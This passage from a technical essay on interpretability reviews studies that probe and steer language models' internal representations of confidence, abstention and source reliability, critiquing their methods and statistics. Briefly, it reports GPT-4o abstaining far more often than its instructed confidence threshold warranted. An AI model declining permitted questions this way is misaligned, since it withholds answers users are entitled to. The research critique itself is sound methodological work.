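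The direction for "unknown" was the average activation for questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the average for questions with at least one. The table gives the change in how often the models abstained, in percentage points.

| Questions and push | LLaMA | Qwen | Gemma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain errors, pushed towards "unknown" | +44 | +30 | +18 |
| Uncertain errors, pushed in a random direction with the same side effect | +7 | +9 | +1 |
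| Confident errors, pushed towards "unknown" | +5 | +4 | +2 |
| Correct answers, pushed towards "unknown" | +7 | +3 | +1 |

Steering along the direction clearly has more effect than steering along a random one. But the random direction also affected uncertain errors more than confident ones, even at higher strengths. Answers the model was already likely to change seem to change under any disturbance, so this difference is not by itself evidence that the direction tracks uncertainty.

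The labels weaken the result further. The models abstained on most questions even without steering, and abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the group with no correct answer. The direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will decline from those it will get right. Steering along it produces more abstentions, which is useful but not surprising, and doesn't show that the model represents what it doesn't know. Sadeghi and Becker did not test a direction computed from wrong answers alone.

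Six answers are also too few to establish that a model can't answer a question. If it has a 15% chance of giving the right answer each time, all five samples will miss it 44% of the time. Steering rarely recovered answers that the model could reach. Each model had 33 to 71 wrong answers where at least one sample had been right. Steering corrected 11% of these in LLaMA and 3% in the other two models, compared with 6% to 9% for a random direction.

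### How unreliable steering is

An average effect can hide many inputs on which steering backfires. If steering raises the model's trust by 3 points on two-thirds of the texts and lowers it by 3 points on the rest, the average is a 1-point rise, which looks like a small but consistent success.

Tan and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as short-sightedness. On several sets, steering moved almost half of the inputs the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested the same Llama model on 36 sets and found that about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across sets.

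Part of the variation comes from irrelevant features of the question. Tan and colleagues balanced the training examples so that the desired answer was A as often as B, but the models were still easier to steer towards A on some sets and towards B on others. Balancing the data, as in the Harwick passages, prevents the direction from simply encoding the letter, but doesn't ensure that steering works equally well for both letters. The tester should therefore report results for each answer position separately. Steering also tended to work less well when the prompt differed from the one used to compute the direction, for example by telling the model to suppress the behaviour.

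Braun and colleagues found that steering tends to have a larger average effect and fewer reversals when the differences between individual pairs of activations point the same way, and when the two groups are clearly separated along the mean difference. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with steerability in several model families. A tester can measure both agreement and separation before steering, but they are only rough guides. For example, Gemma's direction for truthfulness steered well even though it barely separated the groups.

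If the "property" were really several properties under one name, the pair differences would point in inconsistent directions. A single average direction would then suit some inputs and not others, and changing the steering strength could not fix this. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation, attributing the failures mainly to inconsistency in the directions of the pair differences, not to variation in their size.

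*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers another explanation for reversals. A mean difference contains a small component along "sharp" directions, where a tiny push strongly changes the model's output. Steering along those directions alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs. Removing the component left the mean difference almost unchanged (cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original) but improved steering of free text in all 25 conditions tested. If this holds up, a reversal may sometimes come from this component, and a tester could try removing it before concluding that the property has no influence.

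Success in one model is weak evidence of success in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. One of them, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, without adding a direction. It had worked well on the first Llama models. Across ten models, even with the best settings for each, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA in two, left it unchanged in five and lowered it in three. The other two methods insert activations that summarise examples of a task, and their results varied just as widely. When Luo and colleagues computed mean differences from a new set of factual claims, steering did not reliably improve accuracy in any of three models.

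The forecaster example required an average shift of at least 10 percentage points. Given these results, its causal claim should also require that no more than perhaps 20% of records move the wrong way.

### What a successful push proves

If steering passes all these checks, the tester knows that this change, at this layer and these tokens, is enough to alter the output as predicted. This doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction.

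Makelov and colleagues' tiny network shows that steering can change the output through a component the network never uses. Adding 1 to the network's second component always raises the output by 2, but that component is zero on every real input. A mean-difference direction avoids this problem, because a component that never varies can't differ between two averages. Steering along it can still push components that do vary far beyond their usual range.

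The natural unit for the size of a steering push is the difference between the mean activations for reliable and unreliable sources, because adding that difference once moves the average for unreliable sources exactly onto the average for reliable ones. An effect that appears only at five times that size is poor evidence about ordinary texts. The tester should therefore report the size of the push in this unit, along with the side effect.

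The effect of steering can also depend on when researchers apply it. Martorell and Bianchi steered one LLaMA model only while it processed the conversation before the rating question. This moved the probe's score on the model's last response by 9 to 16 times its normal standard deviation but barely changed three of the four ratings. The fourth, for focus, moved 29% as much as when they steered throughout. Steering only from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the effect of steering throughout. These results suggest that the rating depends mostly on activations the model computes after it reads the question. If they had only steered throughout, they could easily have concluded that the rating depends on how happy or interested the model's earlier response was.

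## Worked case: a model's confidence in its own answers

"The model knows when it is likely to be wrong" combines several claims that need separate tests:

- Predicted accuracy: a linear probe on the model's activations predicts how often the model will answer a question correctly, and does so better than a baseline that sees only the question.
- Stated confidence: changing the activations that carry this information changes the confidence the model states.
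- Abstention: changing the same activations changes whether the model answers or declines to answer.

The first is a decodability claim and the other two are causal claims, so a model can satisfy some and not others.

### Predicting how often the model will be right

Miao and Ungar tested the first claim on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times with random sampling and used the share of correct answers as the label. They prompted each model either to solve the problem, to rate from 0 to 100 its confidence that it could solve it, or to do both. They then fitted ridge probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, recorded before the model had generated anything.

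The measure of success was R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, R² on test questions reached 0.55 for accuracy and 0.85 for stated confidence.

The activation at the end of the prompt is the same in all 50 attempts at a question, so this probe can only rank questions and can't distinguish a correct attempt from a wrong one. Testing the claim that the model knows a particular answer is wrong would require activations from after that answer.

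A probe that ranks questions by expected accuracy may also be detecting their difficulty. The MATH benchmark, one of the four question sets, grades its problems by difficulty, and a probe that detected those grades would predict accuracy fairly well. Miao and Ungar report no baseline that uses only the question, so their R² of 0.55 supports the claim that accuracy is decodable but not the stronger claim that the model carries information about its own ability. To test the stronger claim, one could compare how well the probe predicts the model's accuracy and a second model's accuracy on the same questions. If the probe detects only difficulty, it should predict both about equally well.

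A model may also not have a single direction for accuracy. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a separate correctness probe for each of 16 question sets, covering trivia, science, mathematics and programming. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were 58% to 76% accurate at the best layer, against 50% for guessing, but most did little better than guessing on other question sets. The main exceptions were that probes often transferred well among the three mathematics sets and among some of the factual sets. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity condition, this is evidence against a single representation of "I am likely to be wrong".

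#### Comparing the probe with what the model says

A probe is most interesting if it can identify errors that the model's stated confidence does not reveal. Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe with the stated confidence of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events from retrieved articles. The model reasons in text, then states an answer and a probability. The probe and the stated probability separated correct from incorrect forecasts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated probability. When the model stated a probability of 75%, its forecasts were correct only 44% of the time.

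The equal AUROCs suggest that this model's stated probability is as informative as the probe about which forecasts are right, despite the paper's title, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. The two differ in scale, which a tester could probably correct by remapping the stated probabilities. The probe multiplies pairs of weighted sums at each token and averages the products over the text. It is therefore not linear in a single activation, and its success doesn't establish linear decodability.

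The evidence was stronger in other models. In GLM-4.5-Air, a probe had an AUROC of 0.783, against 0.691 for stated confidence. Some of the reasoning texts already mentioned a probability, which the probe could have detected. Without those texts, the probe's advantage was 0.110 (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). In the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar correction left an advantage of 0.055, and the interval included zero. On competition mathematics, a probe applied to Qwen3-8B just before its final answer reached 0.894, compared with 0.752 for the best score from the model's output, which was based on token probabilities.

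So some models' activations contain information about errors that is missing from their outputs. The amount depends on the model and its training. Sarfati and colleagues repeated the mathematics test after training Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence, and the probe's advantage shrank from 0.143 to 0.064.

### Whether stated confidence uses the accuracy information

Miao and Ungar's main evidence that stated confidence doesn't use the accuracy information is the cosine similarity below 0.04 between the two probe directions.

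The similarity of 0.04 is weak evidence that accuracy and stated confidence are separate, partly because random directions are usually nearly orthogonal. The two probes also used activations from different prompts, and Poulis and colleagues found that changing the prompt can make a direction for truth almost orthogonal to the original. Cohen and colleagues found that most of their correctness directions in Llama-3.1-8B were nearly orthogonal to one another, although all of them predicted the same property. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two accuracy probes trained on separate halves of the questions. If that were also close to zero, 0.04 would not show that accuracy and stated confidence are separate.

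Miao and Ungar ran a better test in their appendix, using the same activations for both properties. They found ten directions for each property and projected them out. Removing the accuracy directions left the confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its R², and removing the confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. Removing a property's own ten directions reduced its R² to about zero, so the removal worked. These results are good evidence that most of the information about each property is separately decodable. However, the accuracy directions' unique contribution to predicting the accuracy labels was an R² of just 0.17 to 0.28, so these activations carried much less accuracy information than the main result suggests.

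The accuracy direction could still causally affect stated confidence, even though the two have separate directions. A later layer could use the activation along the accuracy direction to compute the stated number, which the model then represents along another direction. The direct test is to push activations along the accuracy direction and see whether stated confidence changes. Miao and Ungar steered only along the direction for stated confidence, so their experiments don't test the second claim.

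#### The reversal when the model solves and rates

Miao and Ungar also compared two mean-difference directions, one for high against low stated confidence and one for high against low accuracy. The cosine similarity between these directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21 when the prompt asked only for a rating, but fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15, when it asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the effort of solving a hard problem raises the model's stated confidence.

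Reasoning can't be the cause, because these activations were taken before the model had generated any text. The version of the prompt in the paper's appendix also asks for the rating before the solution.

A simpler possible explanation for the similarity of −0.63 is that, with this prompt, the model tended to state higher confidence on questions it got wrong more often. Suppose there are two easy and two hard questions, and the model states high confidence only on the hard ones. The high-confidence group is then the low-accuracy group, so one mean difference is exactly the negative of the other, and their cosine similarity is −1 whatever the activations are. This pattern would be an important failure of calibration, but a tester could find it from the printed numbers alone.

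Evidence from another model suggests that reasoning can have little effect on confidence. Sarfati and colleagues made a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model answer immediately by inserting an empty reasoning section. Across questions, its stated confidence without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its stated confidence after reasoning. Its immediate answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions.

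### Where stated confidence forms

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model computes the confidence it states. In the main prompt, Gemma 3 27B sees a trivia question and the answer it gave earlier, then has to pick one of ten confidence levels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The model might compute its confidence only at the end of the prompt, where it has to state it, or it might compute it just after reading the answer, store the result, and retrieve it later.

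The activation at the newline right after the answer distinguishes these hypotheses because it can't depend on the later request for a rating. If changing this activation in the right way raises or lowers the rating, it already contained something relevant to confidence.

Several interventions gave this result. Steering along a confidence direction had the largest effect on the rating at layers 21 to 25 of the model's 62 when applied at the newline, and at layers 30 to 35 when applied at the final token of the prompt. Steering at the token right after the newline did not change the rating. In a patching experiment, Kumaran and colleagues replaced the answer's tokens with average vectors, which reduced the rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the newline in layer 25 recovered 24% of the lost confidence, compared with −1% at the next token.

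The newline might carry only the content of the answer, so they also exchanged newline activations between different questions. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse exchange raised the rating of the low-confidence question. Exchanges between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

To trace how the confidence information reaches the final token, they blocked some tokens from attending to others. With a short prompt, blocking the final token from attending to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking it from attending to the newline changed about 21%. With the longer main prompt, blocking the final token from attending to the newline had no effect, probably because the information also travelled through the many tokens in between. When no later token could attend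 to the last token of the answer, 50% of ratings changed. Allowing only the newline to attend to it reduced this to 20%. The newline therefore seems to be an important store of the information but not the only one. In Magistral, a model that reasons in text before answering, replacing the newline's activation with an average had no more effect than the control, and probes could also decode confidence from the reasoning text.

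These experiments support Kumaran and colleagues' caching account for this kind of prompt. They are less conclusive about whether the model evaluates its answers automatically while generating them. The prompt opens by introducing a question "together with an answer you previously provided", and this wording could itself lead the model to assess the answer before it reaches the request for a rating.

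#### Staying close to ordinary activations

An intervention can change a rating merely by producing an activation unlike any the model normally has. To check for this, Kumaran and colleagues compared each altered activation with the original. The cosine similarity stayed above 0.99, and the length changed by at most about 10%. As a baseline, they measured how much unaltered activations at the same position differ between questions. The middle 90% of cosine similarities between questions ranged from 0.997 to 1.000, and the middle 90% of length ratios ranged from 0.90 to 1.11.

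The lengths pass this test, but "above 0.99" doesn't guarantee that the directions do. A similarity of 0.997 is an angle of 4.4 degrees, and 0.99 is 8.1 degrees, so an alteration could meet the stated limit and still turn the activation by more than the angle between the activations for almost any two questions. Cosine similarity is also a coarse measure when the activations for all questions are nearly parallel.

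The comparison with the next token is more convincing. In the patching experiment, the activations at both positions had a similarity of 0.999 to the originals before restoration, yet restoration had an effect at only one position. Swapping activations between questions is also safer than steering because each inserted activation comes from a real input, although it may not fit its new context.

#### What the stored signal is about

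Kumaran and colleagues argue that the stored signal is a rich evaluation of the answer's quality, not just a summary of its token probabilities. Six such summaries together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and adding the newline's activation explained a further 38%.

This shows that stated confidence depends on more than those summaries, but the additional variation need not reflect correctness. It could come from the topic, the type of answer or how familiar a name is. The average log probability of the answer's tokens predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.71 for stated confidence. So even if the model does evaluate its answers in a richer way, its stated confidence predicts its errors slightly less well than the average log probability does.

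The probes also give a clear example of information that can be decoded but has no influence. They decoded both stated confidence and correctness at tokens where steering and patching had no effect, including the token right after the newline.

### Components that respond to the model's own answer

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They used two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. When the answer was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one in the conversation and asked for the rating again. They measured confidence as the average logit for a set of high numbers minus the average for a set of low ones.

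They focused on cases where inserting the correct answer sharply lowered this measure, and traced which connections between components accounted for the difference. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the model's preference for high numbers. Most of the important components were feed-forward networks in the middle and late layers, and the important components were largely the same across question sets.

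When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen answered "architect", but the correct answer is "politician". To test what these components respond to, Zhao and colleagues ran a control, reported in the appendix, in which they replaced "architect" with "politician" and with other substitutes. The measure of confidence fell by a similar amount each time.

| Answer inserted in place of the model's own | Example | Average change in the measure |
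| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Correct answer, differently worded | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated phrase of similar length | board game | −8.68 |

In these cases, Qwen was more confident in its own answer than in any replacement, right or wrong. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components write the model's confidence in the answer it gave rather than in the correct one. They had selected cases where inserting the correct answer lowered confidence, so the result doesn't describe all of the model's answers. In another group, where inserting the correct answer raised confidence, none of the ten most important components were the same.

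#### Whether answering and uncertainty share components

An earlier study, *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. It concluded that the same parts of a model produce its answers and its uncertainty. The study used eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. A logistic probe on the last layer's activation predicted how many of 32 answers to a question would be correct, and the study treated the probe's output as the model's uncertainty.

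They then blanked out the subject of a question, such as "Google Street View", and restored the original activation at one place at a time. They predicted that each restoration would bring back the same share of the probe's lost confidence as of the correct answer's lost probability. This rule had an R² above 0.6 for most questions they analysed. In another test, they switched off one component at a time. Changes in the probe's output predicted changes in accuracy better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and question set, although the median R² was only 0.33.

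The two studies are compatible because they use "uncertainty" to mean different things. Teplica and colleagues measured a probe's prediction of accuracy, while Zhao and colleagues measured the confidence the model was about to state. When Zhao and colleagues compared the ten components behind stated confidence with the ten behind the answer itself, the overlap was only 0.18 on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical lists).

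Teplica and colleagues' design also makes some sharing between the probe and the answer unsurprising. A probe that predicts whether the model can answer a question about Google Street View needs information about Google Street View, and the model needs such information to answer. Any part of the model that carries information about the subject will therefore affect both. Teplica and colleagues did not test whether the probe's signal affects what the model writes.

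### Why better calibration doesn't settle the question

Miao and Ungar built a steering direction for stated confidence by varying the notes in the prompt. One note described the model as "extremely uncertain" about its mathematical abilities, others were encouraging, and some prompts had no note. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when stated confidence was below 25% from the average when it was above 75%. Comparing activations within the same question removes differences in difficulty and topic. The table gives each base model's average stated confidence, in percent, at five of the seven steering strengths.

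| Model and questions | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 23.1 | 57.2 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 18.2 | 37.4 | 45.3 | 55.1 | 85.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 29.3 | 48.6 | 66.0 | 82.1 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common misconceptions | 52.6 | 56.3 | 60.2 | 61.4 | 64.1 |

A direction computed only from mathematics questions also changed stated confidence on trivia, general knowledge and misconceptions. Directions from base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions. Stated confidence therefore seems to have a more uniform direction than accuracy, since probes for accuracy usually failed to transfer in Cohen and colleagues' experiments.

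The pushes were very large, though, since a strength of 0.75 adds a vector three-quarters as long as the average activation. Miao and Ungar report no random-direction control and no measure of side effects, so it is unclear how much of the change at the extremes is specific to this direction. The notes also told the model how cautious to be, so the direction may represent an instruction to sound cautious rather than an estimate of the model's chance of success.

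They then used the direction to improve calibration. A probe predicted the model's accuracy on a question, and a lookup curve gave the steering strength that usually produces that level of stated confidence. ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral, and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. These are reductions by factors of about 4.0, 10.6 and 3.4, whereas the paper's summary gives 4 to 7.

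This method makes a model state better confidence numbers. It doesn't show that the model uses its own information about its accuracy, because the researchers read that information with a probe and use it to set the steering strength. They could have gotten much the same numbers by printing the probe's prediction.

Zhao and colleagues also improved calibration by altering the ten most important components. Their results for Llama on PopQA, a set of questions about people and things on Wikipedia, show why ECE is not enough.

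| Intervention | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| Steering at strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| Replacing activations with an average | 0.018 | 0.161 |

Replacing the activations gave a lower ECE than steering but a higher Brier score. The answers were the same in every row, so replacement most likely reduced resolution, making the ratings more like those of a constant predictor. Zhao and colleagues report no AUROC, which would have tested this directly. Platt scaling, an ordinary method of remapping the stated numbers, achieved a lower ECE than either intervention in all four of their comparisons.

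### Whether confidence determines abstention

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested the third claim in four phases, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each:

1. The model had to choose an answer. The researchers took the probability of its choice, rescaled to improve calibration, as its confidence.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain.
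3. The researchers steered the model while it had the option to abstain.
4. They told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold.

GPT-4o, the main model for the phases that don't need access to activations, answered 63.7% of questions correctly in the first phase. In the second, it abstained on 56.6% and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention much better than several alternatives, including the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o answered it correctly over 20 other runs. Once the analysis included confidence, difficulty added little to the prediction.

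But confidence was far from determining abstention. Its pseudo-R² was 0.106, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average rate. The reported AUROC of GPT-4o's confidence was 0.90. If the model had answered only the 43% of questions where it was most confident, its accuracy would have been roughly 94%, assuming normally distributed scores with equal variance. Its actual accuracy was 69.1%, which suggests that something other than confidence affected many of its decisions.

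In the fourth phase, both the threshold and first-phase confidence affected how often GPT-4o abstained. The fitted threshold at which it abstained half the time was

$$T = 1.80 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6 ,$$

with both quantities in percent. At 80% confidence, $T$ is about 46%. So GPT-4o would abstain half the time when told to answer if it was more than 46% sure, even though its confidence was 80%. It followed the instruction in the right direction but was far too cautious.

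#### The steering experiment

The third phase used Gemma 3 27B because it needed access to activations. The steering direction came from 50 questions that the model had answered correctly with the abstention option present. For each one, the researchers computed a margin,

$$m = \max_{i \le 4} C_i - C_5 ,$$

where $C_1$ to $C_4$ are the calibrated probabilities of the four answers and $C_5$ is the probability of abstaining. The direction was the average activation for 25 questions with a high margin minus the average for 25 with a low one.

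On 500 new questions, the model abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%. These pushes were at most 6% of the length of the activation, far smaller than Miao and Ungar's.

It is less clear whether this is a direction for confidence, because the margin includes the probability of abstaining. The two groups' average margins were 0.52 and 0.02. The best answer's probability accounted for 0.35 of the difference, and the probability of abstaining accounted for 0.15. The direction therefore partly separates questions where the model was close to printing "5" from those where it was not. Pushing along it could change how often the model prints "5" without changing any estimate of whether its answer is right. Sadeghi and Becker's direction for "unknown" had a similar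 problem, because most of the examples used to find it were already abstentions.

The paper's reason for this choice is that steering directions should come from the context in which researchers apply them, and only the second phase includes the decision to abstain. This is a sensible way to find a direction that works, but it makes it harder to tell what the direction represents.

#### The mediation analysis

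The paper also tries to show how steering works. It attributes 67.1% of the effect to "confidence redistribution", a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The measure of redistribution is the change in the margin. Writing $m'$ for the margin with steering, it is

$$M = m' - m .$$

Gemma always printed its most probable token, so it abstained when $m'$ was below zero, that is, when $M < -m$. The supposed cause and the outcome therefore come from the same probabilities. Any intervention, whatever its mechanism, has to lower $M$ to make the model abstain when it otherwise wouldn't.

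Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.40, the other three share 0.35, and abstaining has 0.25. An intervention only doubles the weight of "5", the abstain option. After dividing by the new total of 1.25, the best answer has 0.32 and abstaining has 0.40, so the model abstains. The margin has fallen from 0.15 to −0.08, and $M$ is −0.23. The analysis would count this as confidence redistribution, although the four answers keep the same odds relative to one another. The 67.1% figure is therefore not evidence that steering acts on an estimate of correctness. The measure of the decision rule has a similar problem, because it comes from curves fitted to the model's abstentions.

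Three tests could distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers could build the direction from first-phase activations, when the model could not abstain, and use it in the second phase. They could apply the existing direction in the first phase and see whether the model becomes more confident in its answers. Or they could give the abstention option a different number. If the direction represents confidence, it should pass all three tests.

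The paper's probes show that the first of these is feasible. At the last token before the answer in the first phase, they predicted calibrated confidence with an R² of 0.58 and stated confidence with an R² of 0.39. But they predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for calibrated confidence. Once the two confidence measures were accounted for, information about correctness did not help predict abstention. So for Gemma on these questions, even if confidence were conclusively shown to drive abstention, abstaining would be only weakly linked to being wrong. The steering results fit this. Gemma's accuracy was 59.2% when it answered 33.5% of the questions and 53.7% when it answered 93% of them.

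### Which claim each study supports

| Study | Models and prompts | Predicted accuracy | Stated confidence | Abstention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Miao and Ungar | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters; solve, rate, or both | Decodable per question, but no question-only baseline | Decodable and steerable; no test of whether accuracy information affects it | Not tested |
| Cohen and colleagues | Models of 1–14 billion parameters; 16 question sets | Decodable, mostly along different directions for different question sets | Not tested by intervention | Not tested by intervention |
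| Sarfati and colleagues | Forecasting models, two GLM models and Qwen3-8B; reasoning before the answer | Decodable; more informative than the model's output in some models but not in the main forecaster | No intervention on activations | Not tested |
| Teplica and colleagues | Eight models of 2–13 billion parameters; factual questions | Decodable; depends largely on the same components as the answer | Not tested | Not tested |
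| Kumaran and colleagues | Mainly Gemma 3 27B; rating an answer shown in the prompt | Decodable after the answer | Strong causal evidence for a stored signal, which need not track correctness | Not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Mainly two models of 3 billion parameters; answer first, then rate | Not tested | Causal evidence for components that, in the selected cases, favour the model's own answer whether or not it is right | Not tested |
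| *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* | GPT-4o and three others; steering only in Gemma 3 27B; multiple choice | Barely decodable before the answer in Gemma | Decodable before the answer in Gemma; not steered | Confidence predicts it; steering changes it, but perhaps through a direction for choosing to abstain |

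## Worked case: the reliability of what the model reads

The claim "the model represents how reliable this source is" needs splitting in the same way as the claim about confidence. Researchers have studied four properties that could count as reliability here, and for each property there is one claim of each kind.

| Property | Decodability claim: a linear probe predicts | Causal claim: changing the activations changes |
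| --- | --- | --- |
| Reputation | How raters judge the outlet | How far the model believes the outlet |
| Soundness of method | Whether the method suits the question and the statistics are possible | The weight the model gives the source's figure |
| Strength of evidence | How much evidence supports a statement | How firmly the model asserts the statement |
| Hedging | How certain the wording is | How certain the model's own summary sounds |

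Reputation has the best causal evidence, though even that covers only one-word answers. For hedging there is hardly any evidence of either kind.

### Preferences between kinds of source

*Whose Facts Win?* shows that 11 of 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. Each model saw two tables that disagreed about one attribute of an invented person, product or event, and had to choose an answer. The sources were also invented, so the models could not have learned their individual track records.

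The answers change with the source, so some information about the source must reach the output, but that information need not be about reliability. Official-sounding names might raise the probability of the facts next to them just because such names often accompany correct tables in the training data. The preference was also easy to override. When the experimenters printed a social media user's table twice under the same name, the models favoured it over the government agency's table. Naming two different users above a single copy had much less effect, so the models responded more to repeated text than to a second source.

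Asking the models directly isn't enough, because their answers can contradict the preferences they show when sources conflict. The experimenters also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 combinations of model and type of comparison, the stated preference and the one measured in the conflicts were both significant but opposite.

The experiments used only answer probabilities, so they did not test whether credibility can be decoded from the model's activations or whether those activations cause its preference. A tester could train a probe to predict how strongly a model favours some kinds of source, then test it on other kinds. This would show whether the model has one scale for credibility or a separate preference for each kind. Swapping the activations at the agency's name with those at the user's name would test whether they produce the preference.

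### The reputation of news outlets

Liao and Cao did examine activations, in vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They showed the models screenshots of six neutral articles under the names of eight real outlets. They asked "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and scored the response as the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". In their main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average score ranged from 6.3 for the New York Times to −4.6 for the National Enquirer.

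These scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. With only eight outlets, the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. Most of the correlation comes from the gap between two groups. The website rates four of the outlets high and four low, and the model scores every outlet in the high group above every outlet in the low one. If the order within each group were random, the correlation would still average 0.76. Among the low-rated outlets, the model ranks the Daily Mail, the Daily Mirror and The Sun in the reverse of the website's order. Liao and Cao describe the website's ratings as contested and centred on English-language media.

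A probe that classified outlets as high- or low-rated was perfect in every layer, even the first. Liao and Cao discounted this result because they thought the probe was using the outlets' names as a shortcut. But it was also perfect on outlets left out of its training, which memorised names can't explain. Page layout might explain it, because the study gave the four high-rated outlets a broadsheet layout and the other four a tabloid one.

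They then trained ridge probes to predict the model's own score for outlets left out of training. R² peaked at 0.79 at layer 19 of 28. Judging by the published scores, a probe that detected only the layout would reach about 0.49, so layer 19 probably carries information beyond the layout. Because the label was the model's verdict and not the website's rating, the experiment shows that a tester can decode the coming verdict from layer 19, but it doesn't show that the outlet's actual reliability is decodable.

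#### Patching and steering the verdict

In the patching experiment, Liao and Cao took the activation at the last token of a Daily Mail prompt and inserted it into a National Enquirer prompt with the same article and layout. Up to layer 18, this transferred at most 5% of the difference in score between the two prompts. At layer 19 it transferred 37%, and at layer 21, 85%. This shows only that information about the outlet reaches the last token in layers 19 to 21. Liao and Cao conclude that the model forms its credibility judgment in those layers, but it could have computed the judgment earlier, at the positions for the outlet's name, and then copied it to the last token, much as Kumaran and colleagues found for stated confidence. Patching the positions for the outlet's name would distinguish these possibilities.

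The steering experiment used a direction that was active mainly for outlets with low scores. It came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Liao and Cao also wrote two versions of each article with the same facts, one citing named people and public records, the other citing anonymous sources in sensational language. The model still gave high-rated outlets an average score of 1.58 when the article was badly sourced, and low-rated outlets an average of −1.00 when it was well sourced.

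Steering the model along the low-credibility direction on prompts with high-rated outlets lowered the 1.58 to −0.76. This narrowed the gap between high-rated and low-rated outlets on badly sourced articles by 41%, while the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to the sourcing. Liao and Cao did not steer the prompts with low-rated outlets, so those scores could not have changed, yet they call the effect selective because those scores stayed the same.

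Steering with this direction might simply make "No" more likely, whatever the question. Liao and Cao don't report testing random directions or unrelated yes-or-no questions. A good test would be to steer the model on a reversed question, where distrust should produce "Yes". They already used such a question to check the ranking of outlets. Another useful test would be whether steering changes how the model uses an outlet's report in a longer text, since a one-word verdict may depend on different activations.

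### Sources whose reliability the experimenter sets

Real outlets differ in many ways besides reliability. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, avoided this problem by using random strings as sources and deciding which would be reliable.

In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B further on definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag standing for the source and "xyz" is an alias for Cleopatra. The training data also contained questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with another tag always contradicted them. In a second stage, the model saw only new definitions, and only the tags indicated which to trust. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had the reliable tag. The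 strings changed in each of 20 runs, so the model's earlier associations with particular strings can't explain the result. When the definitions with each tag were right only half the time, the model no longer treated the tags differently.

However, on questions that asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with definitions that had a completely new tag than with definitions that had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than to trust the reliable one.

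They also trained logistic probes on activations from questions about an alias, to predict which tag had come with its definition. With the usual word order, the probes did no better than guessing. The probes succeeded when the alias came before the tag, probably because the model had then learned to predict the tag from the alias. The tags affected learning with both word orders, so a source's reliability can affect a model's answers without being linearly decodable when it answers.

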